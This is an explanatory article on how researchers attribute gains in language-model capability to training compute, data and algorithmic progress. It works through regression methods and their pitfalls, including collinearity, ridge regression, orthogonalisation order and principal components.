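# Attributing trends in AI capability and AI incidents to compute, data and algorithmic progress

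## The drivers, the outcomes and the question attribution asks

In the study of AI progress, attribution means dividing an observed trend among its causes. Researchers have most often tried to do this for the improvement of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Newer models do better on most tests than older ones, but developers increased computing power, used more and better data, and improved training methods over the same few years, so the effects are hard to separate. The rise in reported incidents involving AI systems is hard to attribute for similar reasons, and also because far more people now use AI.

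Because all these causes grew together, the history of the models does not show on its own what each one contributed. A model from 2025 that beats one from 2022 may have had fifty times the computation, a cleaner training set and a dozen technical refinements. Isolating the effect of computation would require retraining the 2022 design at the 2025 scale, and developers rarely have a reason to pay for that. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay published by the research institute Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho notes that data on existing models do not show how good GPT-4 would have become if OpenAI had scaled it up ten times with the techniques of its day.

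### The drivers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes in training. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

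Data quantity, D, is already counted in training compute. With N fixed, doubling the tokens doubles the compute, so a study that attributes an improvement to compute has usually included the effect of the extra data. Data quality, by contrast, is how much a model learns from each token. Developers raise it by filtering web text, adjusting the mix of sources and generating synthetic text for particular tasks. It has no agreed unit, and most datasets of AI models have no column for it.

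Algorithmic progress is a fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The usual measurements include anything that lets a developer do more with the same compute, although the name suggests only new model designs and training procedures. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Ho prefers "software progress" and calls the older name "probably a bit of a misnomer", because much of the gain may come from better data.

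Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Suppose a developer trained one model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and another with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, by which time better algorithms and data had cut the compute needed for any given performance to a quarter of its 2022 level. The newer model then has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 terms, 40 times that of the older one. Taking base-10 logarithms turns the product 10 × 4 = 40 into the sum 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, so training compute accounts for about 62% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

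The division is easy only because the example gives the factor of four. For real models that factor is unknown, and estimates of it vary widely. The example also assumes that the saving is the same at every scale. Epoch AI explains in its essay that an innovation may save a larger fraction of the compute in a large training run than in a small one, in which case a single efficiency figure is meaningful only if the scale is stated.

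The corresponding measure for a single innovation is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the innovation's effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) shows how to calculate it for post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training. An analyst measures performance at compute C with and without the enhancement, then estimates the compute C′ that would reach the higher performance without it. The gain is C′/C. Analysts often lack the data to estimate C′, but they may still be able to set a lower bound. For example, if an enhanced model outperforms an unenhanced model with five times its compute, the gain is at least five.

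### The outcomes

The outcome closest to the training process is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a scaling law for loss that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from data. Splitting compute into N and D lets them credit model size and data quantity separately. Loss changes smoothly, which suits statistical analysis, but it is only indirectly related to what users notice.

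Benchmark scores are a closer measure of capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A benchmark therefore stops distinguishing the best models once their scores approach 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach that point within years or even months. To address this, they combine many benchmarks into one scale, using models that were tested on more than one of them.

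The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on this idea. It borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The analysts jointly estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The estimate uses only benchmark results, not release dates or compute. This matters for attribution because an index that assumed steady improvement with compute could not be evidence for it.

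A single index makes sense only if most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. That is high enough to justify a common scale, though specialised models will fit it poorly because the correlation is far from perfect. Epoch AI also warns that the index has the same weakness as the benchmarks it combines, since developers can tune a model to do well on particular ones.

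An attribution depends partly on which outcome is measured. By the institute's conversion, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark from 25% to 72%, but on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, only from 39% to 59%. A driver may therefore look decisive on one benchmark and modest on another just because of where the models stand on each benchmark's curve of score against index.

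Measuring AI incidents requires two outcomes, a count and a rate. The incident count is the number of reported events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of AI use during which an incident could have happened. The count can rise while the rate falls if use grows quickly.

### What a regression coefficient means

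Most published attributions use regression, which fits an equation relating an outcome to several predictors. Each predictor's coefficient is the average difference in the outcome between cases that differ by one unit in that predictor and are alike in the others.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among models from the same period and developer, ten times the compute went with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so this increase multiplies the ratio by about 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about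 95%.

The coefficient comes from comparing models that companies chose to build. It equals the effect of adding compute only if no unmeasured difference between those models is correlated with compute. If a developer reserved its best data for its largest models, for example, the 0.79 includes part of the effect of that data.

### How fast the drivers grow, and why they grow together

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the annual rate is fourfold to sixfold. Training compute has doubled every 5.2 months, for a total increase of roughly 10,000 times.

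Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these rates is about 5.2, close to the yearly growth in compute, and spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because the figures do not all cover the same years, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's longer series, which starts in 2010 and shows growth of 4.4-fold a year, mostly from increased spending.

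Company spending on compute is also growing quickly, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to a data insight of 18 November 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they are not a measure of training compute.

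The same investment pays for the other drivers. In a 2024 Epoch AI study of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, hardware accounted for 47–67% of the total, research staff for 29–49%, and energy for the rest. The staff devise better algorithms, and part of the hardware runs the experiments that test them. Data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is in the billions of dollars, according to Ho's essay. A company that raises a large sum can buy more chips, hire more researchers and commission better data in the same year. Investment is thus a shared driver, a cause that moves several others at once, and this is the main reason their separate contributions are so hard to tell apart. Better models can also increase investment. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to their rising revenue and funding, some of which better models presumably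 earned.

### Three different questions

People who ask "how much of AI progress is due to compute?" may want to know why some current models are better than others, why models have improved over the years, or what would happen if compute stopped growing. These questions can have quite different answers.

Suppose all developers use the same algorithms in any given year, and the algorithms improve every January. Algorithms could then explain most of the improvement in models from one year to the next, even though they would explain none of the differences between models released in the same year.

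Mertens and colleagues attribute about 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models to training compute. Improvements shared by the whole field account for only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample, even though by the same regression they cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. The sample covers two and a half years, so these shares don't come purely from comparing models at one moment. Compute explains more of the improvement in the best model. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the leading model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and they calculate that this alone can account for the whole rise in its score. Better methods, however, explain most of the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score. The smallest model from a major developer to reach such a score needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start.

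Asking what would happen if one driver stopped growing goes further, because the data contain no such case. The question is still practical. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and a few companies cannot increase their share of the supply forever. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) adds that sustaining the recent pace requires exponentially increasing capital.

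The effect of halting growth in training compute depends on how the drivers are connected. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing, effective compute (the product of the two) would grow at about 40% of its former pace on a log scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute available for experiments limits how fast they find them. Under that assumption, halting compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, and growth in effective compute falls towards zero.

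Their outcome is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. In their model the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth. If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they project that AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gives 2029.

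Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research without more compute, and that their empirical check uses only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The check supports a steady relation between training compute and time horizon, but it does not test whether algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did. The size of the delay depends mostly on the assumption that it would.

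A trend can be forecast well without answering any of these questions. Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year in a nearly straight line, and extending that line might predict next year's score very well. This would work whether compute or algorithms had produced all of the gain, as long as both kept growing as before. It also wouldn't explain why two models released in the same month differ. Competing explanations of the trend lead to different predictions only when one driver departs from its past trend while the others continue on theirs, which has rarely happened because the drivers all depend on investment.

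## What correlated drivers do to a regression

When two drivers have grown together, a regression can still separate their effects, but much less precisely than if the drivers had varied independently. Statisticians call strong correlation among predictors collinearity. With two predictors, a short calculation shows how much precision is lost.

### Least squares with two drivers

Suppose an analyst has a list of models, with a capability score, a figure for training compute and a release date for each. The date stands in for algorithmic progress, which nobody records directly. The analyst fits the equation

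y = b_C·c + b_T·t + error

where y is the score, c the logarithm of training compute and t the release date. Ordinary least squares picks the values of b_C and b_T that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The algebra is simplest if the analyst measures y from its mean and standardises both predictors, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both coefficients are then in units of score per standard deviation.

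In an invented example with 30 models, the correlation ρ between log compute and release date is 0.95. The true coefficients are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for time, and the errors have a variance of 0.024. The score therefore has a total variance of 1, of which the two drivers explain 97.6%.

The least-squares coefficient for compute is

b_C = (r_C − ρ·r_T) / (1 − ρ²)

where r_C and r_T are the correlations of the score with compute and with date. Apart from chance, these are 0.98 and 0.97 in the example, so b_C = (0.98 − 0.95 × 0.97) / 0.0975 = 0.6. If the two correlations were the other way round, b_C would be 0.4, and time would look like the more important driver. The ranking of the drivers thus depends on a difference of 0.01 between two correlations. In samples of 30 models, chance alone typically moves that difference by about 0.009.

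To find the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a coefficient, it helps to split c in two. The release date predicts the part ρt, which leaves u = c − ρt. This remainder is uncorrelated with the date and has a variance of 1 − ρ². Only in u does compute vary independently of the date, and the least-squares formula for b_C is equivalent to

b_C = Σuy / Σu²

Replacing y by 0.6c + 0.4t + error turns this into 0.6 + Σ(u × error) / Σu². The last term is the chance error. If σ² is the variance of the errors and n the number of models, the variance of b_C is σ² / Σu², or σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)). With uncorrelated drivers it would be σ²/n. The ratio between the two is the variance inflation factor:

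VIF = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The formula is the same for b_T. With more predictors, ρ² becomes the share of one predictor's variance that all the others explain. The table applies the formula to the example, with the error variance held at 0.024.

| Correlation between drivers | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of each coefficient | Standard error of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
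| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the 30 models give coefficient estimates only about as precise as those from three models with uncorrelated drivers. Getting the standard error back down to 0.03 would take about 300 models. At 0.99, the 95% interval for the time coefficient is 0.4 ± 0.39, so the data are compatible with either almost no effect of time or an effect larger than that of compute.

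### A precise total and an imprecise split

The last column of the table shows that the sum of the coefficients stays precise however closely the drivers move together. The errors in the two coefficients nearly cancel in the sum because models with more compute are almost always later models, so raising b_C and lowering b_T by the same amount barely changes the predictions. The variance of the sum is 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ)), which falls slightly as ρ rises, while the variance of the difference is 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

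This is why the trend is easier to forecast than to attribute. If both drivers rise by another standard deviation, the predicted gain in the score is b_C + b_T, which is 1.0 ± 0.06 at either correlation. If compute stays fixed and only the date advances, the predicted gain is b_T alone, which is 0.4 ± 0.18 at a correlation of 0.95 and 0.4 ± 0.39 at 0.99. At 0.99, progress after compute stops growing might therefore continue at four fifths of its old pace or hardly at all.

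Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are even less certain, because they depend on the ratio b_T/b_C, and an error that raises one coefficient lowers the other. Suppose one standard deviation is a year for release date and a factor of five for log compute. The yearly efficiency gain is then 5 raised to the power b_T/b_C, which is about 2.9-fold for the true coefficients. At a correlation of 0.95, moving b_T across its 95% interval while keeping b_T + b_C at 1 gives estimates from 1.6-fold to 9-fold a year. At 0.99, the estimates range from almost no gain to more than 400-fold.

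A forecaster can avoid the problem by assuming an answer. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, assume that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Their forecast needs only the ratio of the two past growth rates, so collinearity does not affect it. But the assumption also implies that the time horizon stops growing when compute does, which in the invented example amounts to replacing the estimate of 0.4 ± 0.39 with zero.

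Even a precise split might not hold once compute stopped growing, because the equation adds the two effects, while the real drivers may interact. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of capability growth that compute does not explain. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only with enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggests that gains from algorithms can depend on compute. The compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, so a gain that depends on larger training runs can look like one that comes with time.

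### Imprecision and bias

Collinearity alone does not bias least squares. Across many samples of 30 models from the same process, the estimates would average 0.6 and 0.4 at any correlation below 1. The standard errors would also be correct, so their size would show how uncertain the split is.

Leaving out one of the drivers, by contrast, does cause bias. If the analyst in the example regresses the score on compute alone, the coefficient comes out near 0.98 because it also includes the effect of time. Its standard error is only about 0.04, so the estimate looks precise even though it is more than 50% too high. Endogeneity, which is correlation between a driver and unmeasured causes of the score, also causes bias and can occur whether or not the drivers are collinear.

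Ho and colleagues ran into both difficulties in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. When they related capability to log compute across all models with a compute estimate and left out the date, the slope was 0.22 capability units per unit of natural log compute. Within families of models that shared a training recipe, it was 0.168. The higher slope includes some of the effect of better algorithms, so using it lowers their estimate of algorithmic progress at the capability frontier from about 6-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

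Ho and colleagues also fitted the regression with both predictors, which gave an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. At fixed compute, capability rose by 0.37 units a year. They warn that the correlation between compute and algorithmic improvement makes it hard to attribute the gain to either, a difficulty they had already met in their 2024 work on language models. If the equation is right, the interval already includes the loss of precision from collinearity. The larger risk is that the equation is wrong, for example because algorithms have not improved at a constant rate.

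Ho and colleagues' main method avoids the collinearity by estimating the slope for compute within each model family. Models in a family use the same algorithms and data, so the comparison doesn't depend on release date. This leaves a tiny sample of three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which correspond to efficiency gains of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year. Allowing for error within each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues find the broad agreement between their methods somewhat reassuring, but with ranges this wide, agreement between 6-fold and 20-fold is weak evidence for either figure.

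### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is a common remedy for unstable coefficients. As Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, explain, it accepts some bias in return for a smaller variance. With standardised predictors, it minimises

average squared error + k(b_C² + b_T²)

where k is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The second term is a penalty on large coefficients, and at k = 0 the method reduces to ordinary least squares.

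In the two-driver case, the penalty multiplies the sum of the coefficients by (1 + ρ) / (1 + ρ + k) and their difference by (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + k). With ρ = 0.95 and k = 0.1, the sum shrinks by 5% and the difference by two thirds. The estimates in the running example then average 0.51 for compute and 0.44 for time, instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Their standard errors fall from 0.09 to about 0.03, roughly what they would be if the drivers were uncorrelated.

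That apparent precision comes from the penalty. If compute had a true coefficient of 1 and time had no effect, ridge regression with the same k would return averages of 0.64 and 0.31, attributing about a third of the total to time. A strong penalty pulls the two coefficients towards an equal split whatever their true values, because for a given sum, equal coefficients have the smallest squares. The penalty also depends on the units. An analyst who did not standardise the variables and measured compute in doublings instead of factors of ten would get a different split from the same models.

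Hoerl and Kennard note that using ridge estimates is equivalent to starting from a prior belief that the coefficients are scattered around zero. An analyst with good grounds for that belief might reasonably use ridge regression. But in a dispute over whether compute or algorithms matter more, using a prior that treats them alike means assuming part of the answer.

Choosing k carefully does not remove this difficulty. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive k always gives a smaller average squared error in the coefficients than least squares does, but the best value depends on the unknown true coefficients. According to Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression*, there is no consensus on how to estimate that value. Analysts often choose the k that best predicts models left out of the fit. If those models follow the same joint trend, almost any split of credit among the drivers predicts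 them equally well, so the test gives little evidence about which split is right.

Ridge regression is more useful for prediction while the drivers keep moving together, because it shrinks inflated coefficients with little effect on their sum. The danger is that readers will still interpret the individual coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard observe that anyone who treats a collinear regression as a black box must warn its users not to take partial derivatives (the effect of changing one predictor alone), but they call this warning "a useless caution in practice".

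### Exact dependence

If one predictor is an exact combination of others, the variance inflation factor is infinite and no amount of further data of the same kind helps. A regression on log compute, log parameters and log tokens has this defect. Since C ≈ 6ND,

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

If an analyst adds any number s to the coefficients of log N and log D, subtracts s from the coefficient of log C and adjusts the intercept to compensate, every prediction stays the same. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore fit equally well.

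Statistical software usually responds by dropping one of the three variables. The predictions are the same whichever one it drops, but the remaining coefficients change their meaning. Suppose a model's score is 0.3 log N + 0.3 log D, which equals 0.3 log C apart from a constant. A regression on log N and log D gives data a coefficient of 0.3, which is the effect of more tokens for a model of fixed size and includes the effect of the extra compute they take. A regression on log C and log D gives data a coefficient of zero, because with compute fixed, more tokens require a smaller model and the two effects cancel. Both results are correct, so anyone reporting the contribution of data must specify what else is held fixed.

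Some datasets estimate compute from the chips and training time instead of from N and D. The dependence is then only approximate, so the software will return all three coefficients, but they reflect little more than the discrepancies between the two ways of estimating compute.

Social scientists call this difficulty the age-period-cohort problem. They want to know whether an attitude or a disease varies with people's age, the year of the survey or the year of birth. But birth year equals survey year minus age, so they cannot separate the three straight-line trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that, without further constraints, researchers can estimate only the departures from those straight lines. For example, an abrupt change in one survey year would show up in the data, but a steady drift could come from any of several combinations of the three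 trends.

Adding a penalty to the regression does not reliably solve this problem either. Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, simulated data with 13 combinations of known trends and tried to recover them. Ridge regression, which penalises large effects, recovered the true effects well in only 4 cases. Another method, which penalises jumps between neighbouring groups, succeeded in 10. When the methods failed, they tended to estimate almost no trend across birth years because of how the penalty is calculated. Ten age groups observed in ten periods make 19 birth cohorts, so a given slope adds more to the penalty if it runs across cohorts than if it runs across ages or periods.

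### Spurious regression between trends

In the cases so far, the drivers did affect the outcome. But two series that both drift over time can appear closely related even when neither influences the other. Granger and Newbold (1974) showed this in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* using random walks, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step.

Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. A significance test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about five of the 100 pairs, but it found one in roughly 75. In a second simulation, with five unrelated random walks as predictors, the test wrongly found a relationship in 96% of runs, and the predictors appeared to explain 59% of the variance on average.

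The test fails because it assumes that the errors are independent. In a drifting series, each error is close to the one before, so 50 observations contain far less information than 50 independent ones, and the standard error is too small. Collinearity, by contrast, makes the standard errors large but leaves them correct.

A regression of each year's best capability score on that year's largest training run compares two rising series, and a close fit between them is weak evidence of a causal link on its own. For compute there is other evidence, because developers can train a larger version of a model and watch the loss fall. The size of the coefficient is still in doubt, however, because it could also reflect the effects of other things that grew over the same years. Datasets of individual models are less prone to this problem than yearly series, because they contain many models of different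 sizes released at about the same time.

Granger and Newbold recommend differencing, which means using the change from one period to the next instead of the level. With differenced random walks, the test found false relationships in only 2% to 10% of runs. They also cite a study of consumption in the United Kingdom from 1947 to 1962, in which the regression on levels explained 99% of the variance, after correction for the number of predictors, and the regression on changes explained nothing.

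Differencing removes the shared drift but does not settle how to divide a trend between its drivers. Applied to the equation above, with observations a year apart, it gives

Δy = b_C·Δc + constant + Δerror

where Δ denotes the change over the year. The date advances by the same amount every year, so its effect has become the constant. The coefficient for compute now depends on whether capability grew faster in years when compute grew faster than usual. If compute had grown exactly fivefold every year, Δc would also be constant and the two effects would be inseparable.

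Differencing has two further drawbacks. Each change in the score contains the measurement errors of two scores, so the noise grows while the variation in compute shrinks. Differencing also discards the evidence in the levels. Two series may keep a stable relationship over decades, which economists call cointegration, even though their yearly changes are too noisy to show it. Granger and Newbold do not consider differencing a universal solution, and suggest fitting the equation in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

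### Why off-trend models carry most of the information

A model helps to separate the drivers when its log compute differs from what its release date predicts. The variance of b_C is σ² / Σu², where u is this difference for each model. A model exactly on the trend has u = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, however accurately its score is known.

In the running example, the average value of u² is 0.0975. A model whose log compute is one standard deviation above or below the trend has u² = 1, so it contributes as much as ten typical models. Adding one such model to the 30 lowers the standard error of b_C from 0.091 to 0.078. A model two standard deviations off the trend contributes as much as about 40 typical ones. A dataset restricted to each year's leading models is therefore a poor source for attribution, and including small recent models and large old ones makes it much better.

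Researchers who train their own models can create this variation on purpose. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied the equivalent problem for model size and data. Many studies train all their models with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, often about 20, so that D = kN, where k now stands for that ratio. The scaling law for loss then becomes

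L = E + A/N^α + B/(kN)^β

The exponents α and β are usually close, at about 0.34 and 0.28 in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, so the last two terms shrink at nearly the same rate as models grow. If the exponents were equal, the terms would merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The experiments could then determine A + B/k^α precisely but not A and B separately, just as the sum of b_C and b_T can be precise when the split is not. A law fitted this way predicts well for models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters and badly for others.

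Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models to test this. Designs that varied N and D more independently were better at predicting held-out models than collinear designs in 97.3% of comparisons. The models had only 5 to 77 million parameters and shared one architecture and training recipe, so the figure may not carry over to frontier systems, although the algebra does not depend on model size. Kricheli and colleagues also reconstructed the designs of 24 published studies, and 13 of these varied the ratio between N and D too little to meet the team's criterion. Most of the 13 fell short by less than a factor of four, so the split between model size and data is poorly determined, but the fitted law is not useless.

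Analysts of commercial models can only use the off-trend cases that developers happen to produce. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. Within narrow capability bands of 6 to 12 models each, their estimates of the yearly reduction in required compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider these estimates less reliable than their main ones because so few models qualify.

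The estimates are also sensitive to individual off-trend models. If the model one standard deviation above the trend in the running example scores 0.2 higher than expected from its compute and date, b_C rises by about 0.05 and b_T falls by nearly as much. An error in the compute estimate or an unrecorded difference in training can have the same effect. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. The gap arose because the two companies built their models differently, and treating it as one month of algorithmic progress would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year.

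## Orthogonalisation and what it leaves undecided

Orthogonalisation removes the overlap between collinear drivers before the regression is fitted. It replaces a driver with the part of it that is uncorrelated with the others. The variance inflation factors then fall to 1 and the usual symptoms of collinearity disappear. But this only rearranges the same information, so the analyst still has to decide which driver to credit for the overlap.

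### Regressing on a residual

To orthogonalise compute with respect to release date, the analyst regresses log compute on date and keeps the residual, which in the running example is u = c − 0.95t. The analyst then explains the score with u and the date, instead of with log compute and the date. Apart from chance, the new equation is

y = 0.6u + 0.97t + error

Substituting c − 0.95t for u gives 0.6c + 0.4t, as before. The coefficient of compute is still 0.6, but the coefficient of date rises from 0.4 to 0.97 because it now includes the effect of the extra compute that later models usually have.

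The coefficient of compute stays the same because of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which applies to least-squares regressions with any number of predictors. If an analyst regresses one predictor on all the others, then regresses the outcome on the residual alone, the slope equals that predictor's coefficient in the full regression. Residualising a driver therefore adds no information about its effect.

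*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that residualising the predictor is crucial but residualising the outcome is optional. Residualising only the outcome can lead to large errors. In the running example, regressing detrended scores on ordinary log compute gives a slope of about 0.06 instead of 0.6, because most of the variation in log compute is its time trend, which can no longer explain anything in the detrended scores.

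Orthogonalisation doesn't make the estimate more precise either. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) proves that regressing the residualised outcome on the residualised predictor gives the same estimated variance as the full regression, apart from a correction for the number of coefficients. Software given only the two sets of residuals will omit this correction and report a standard error a few per cent too small.

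Changing units can make the result look more precise than it is. If the analyst divides u by its standard deviation of 0.31, the coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.19 and its standard error from 0.09 to 0.03. Both shrink because one unit of the new predictor represents a difference in compute only 0.31 times as large. The estimate is still 6.6 times its standard error.

Both results are algebraic and hold for any dataset, however it was generated. They therefore cannot make a coefficient causal or remove the bias from an unmeasured driver such as data quality.

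### Which driver comes first

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation extends the procedure to a list of drivers. The first driver enters unchanged, and each later driver enters as its residual from a regression on those before it. The resulting predictors are uncorrelated, so the shares of variance they explain add up to the total explained variance. This is convenient for attribution, but the shares depend on the order of the list.

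In the running example, the first driver's share is its squared correlation with the score, which is 0.98² for compute or 0.97² for date. The second driver's share is its squared coefficient times the variance of its residual, which is 0.4² × 0.0975 for date or 0.6² × 0.0975 for compute.

| Order | Share for compute | Share for date | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 96.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
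| Date first | 3.5% | 94.1% | 2.4% |

A researcher could cite the first row to argue that compute explains nearly all progress, and the second to argue that it explains almost none. The data and the fitted values are identical. About 92.5% of the variance is common to the two drivers, and it all goes to whichever comes first. With three drivers there are six possible orders. (The Shapley method in the next section averages over the orders instead of choosing one.)

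Choosing an order requires a causal assumption. Putting compute first makes sense if compute drives algorithmic progress and not the other way round, for example because researchers find better algorithms by running large experiments. The 96.0% then combines the direct effect of compute with its indirect effect through better algorithms, and the 1.6% comes from algorithmic improvements unrelated to compute.

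Putting date first makes sense if whatever the date stands for drives compute. If it stands only for the passage of time, this is easy to defend, because chips can get cheaper and budgets can grow over the years, while compute cannot affect the date. But the 94.1% is then the share attributed to everything that changed with time, including the usual growth of compute, so it would be wrong to call it algorithmic progress. To call it that, the analyst would have to assume that better algorithms caused the growth in compute, perhaps by producing models good enough to attract investors.

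If investment raised both compute and the quality of algorithms, neither order is right, because the overlap reflects investment, which the equation omits.

### Principal components of the drivers

Principal component analysis removes the correlation without putting either driver first. It finds the weighted combination of the variables that varies most across the sample, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For two standardised drivers with a positive correlation, the components are always

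p₁ = (c + t)/√2 and p₂ = (c − t)/√2

In the running example, the two components have variances of 1.95 and 0.05. The first is high for recent models with a lot of compute, and the second is high for models with a lot of compute for their date.

Regressing the score on the components gives coefficients of 0.71 for p₁ (standard error 0.02) and 0.14 for p₂ (standard error 0.13). These are the sum and the difference of the original coefficients, each divided by √2. The sum is again precise, but the difference is too imprecise to show which driver has the larger coefficient.

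Analysts often drop components with little variance. Here p₂ explains only 0.1% of the variance in the score, so dropping it barely affects the fit. But converting the equation back to the original drivers then gives compute and date a coefficient of 0.5 each whenever the true coefficients add up to 1, even if they are 1 and 0. The equal split comes from the method, much as it does with a strong ridge penalty.

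### A general capability component

Researchers apply principal component analysis more often to benchmark scores than to drivers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the first component usually appears to reflect general capability. Researchers may be tempted to use it as a measure of scale, especially when developers do not disclose a model's training compute.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal component analysis for prediction. They applied it to the eight-benchmark scores of 77 base models, which had been through the main training but not the later tuning for chat. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They describe the first as a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second as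 reasoning and the third as programming.

They then compared the components with training compute in each of the 21 model families, such as the Llama 2 models of different sizes. Within a family the relation was close to a straight line:

capability ≈ slope × log compute + intercept

Within a family, compute accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the first component (R² > 0.9). But the slope and intercept differed between families, because some training recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently than others.

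These differences make the component useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on tasks such as three-digit subtraction. The predictions were much more accurate with the components than with training compute. Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of multi-step tasks, although its compute was not public.

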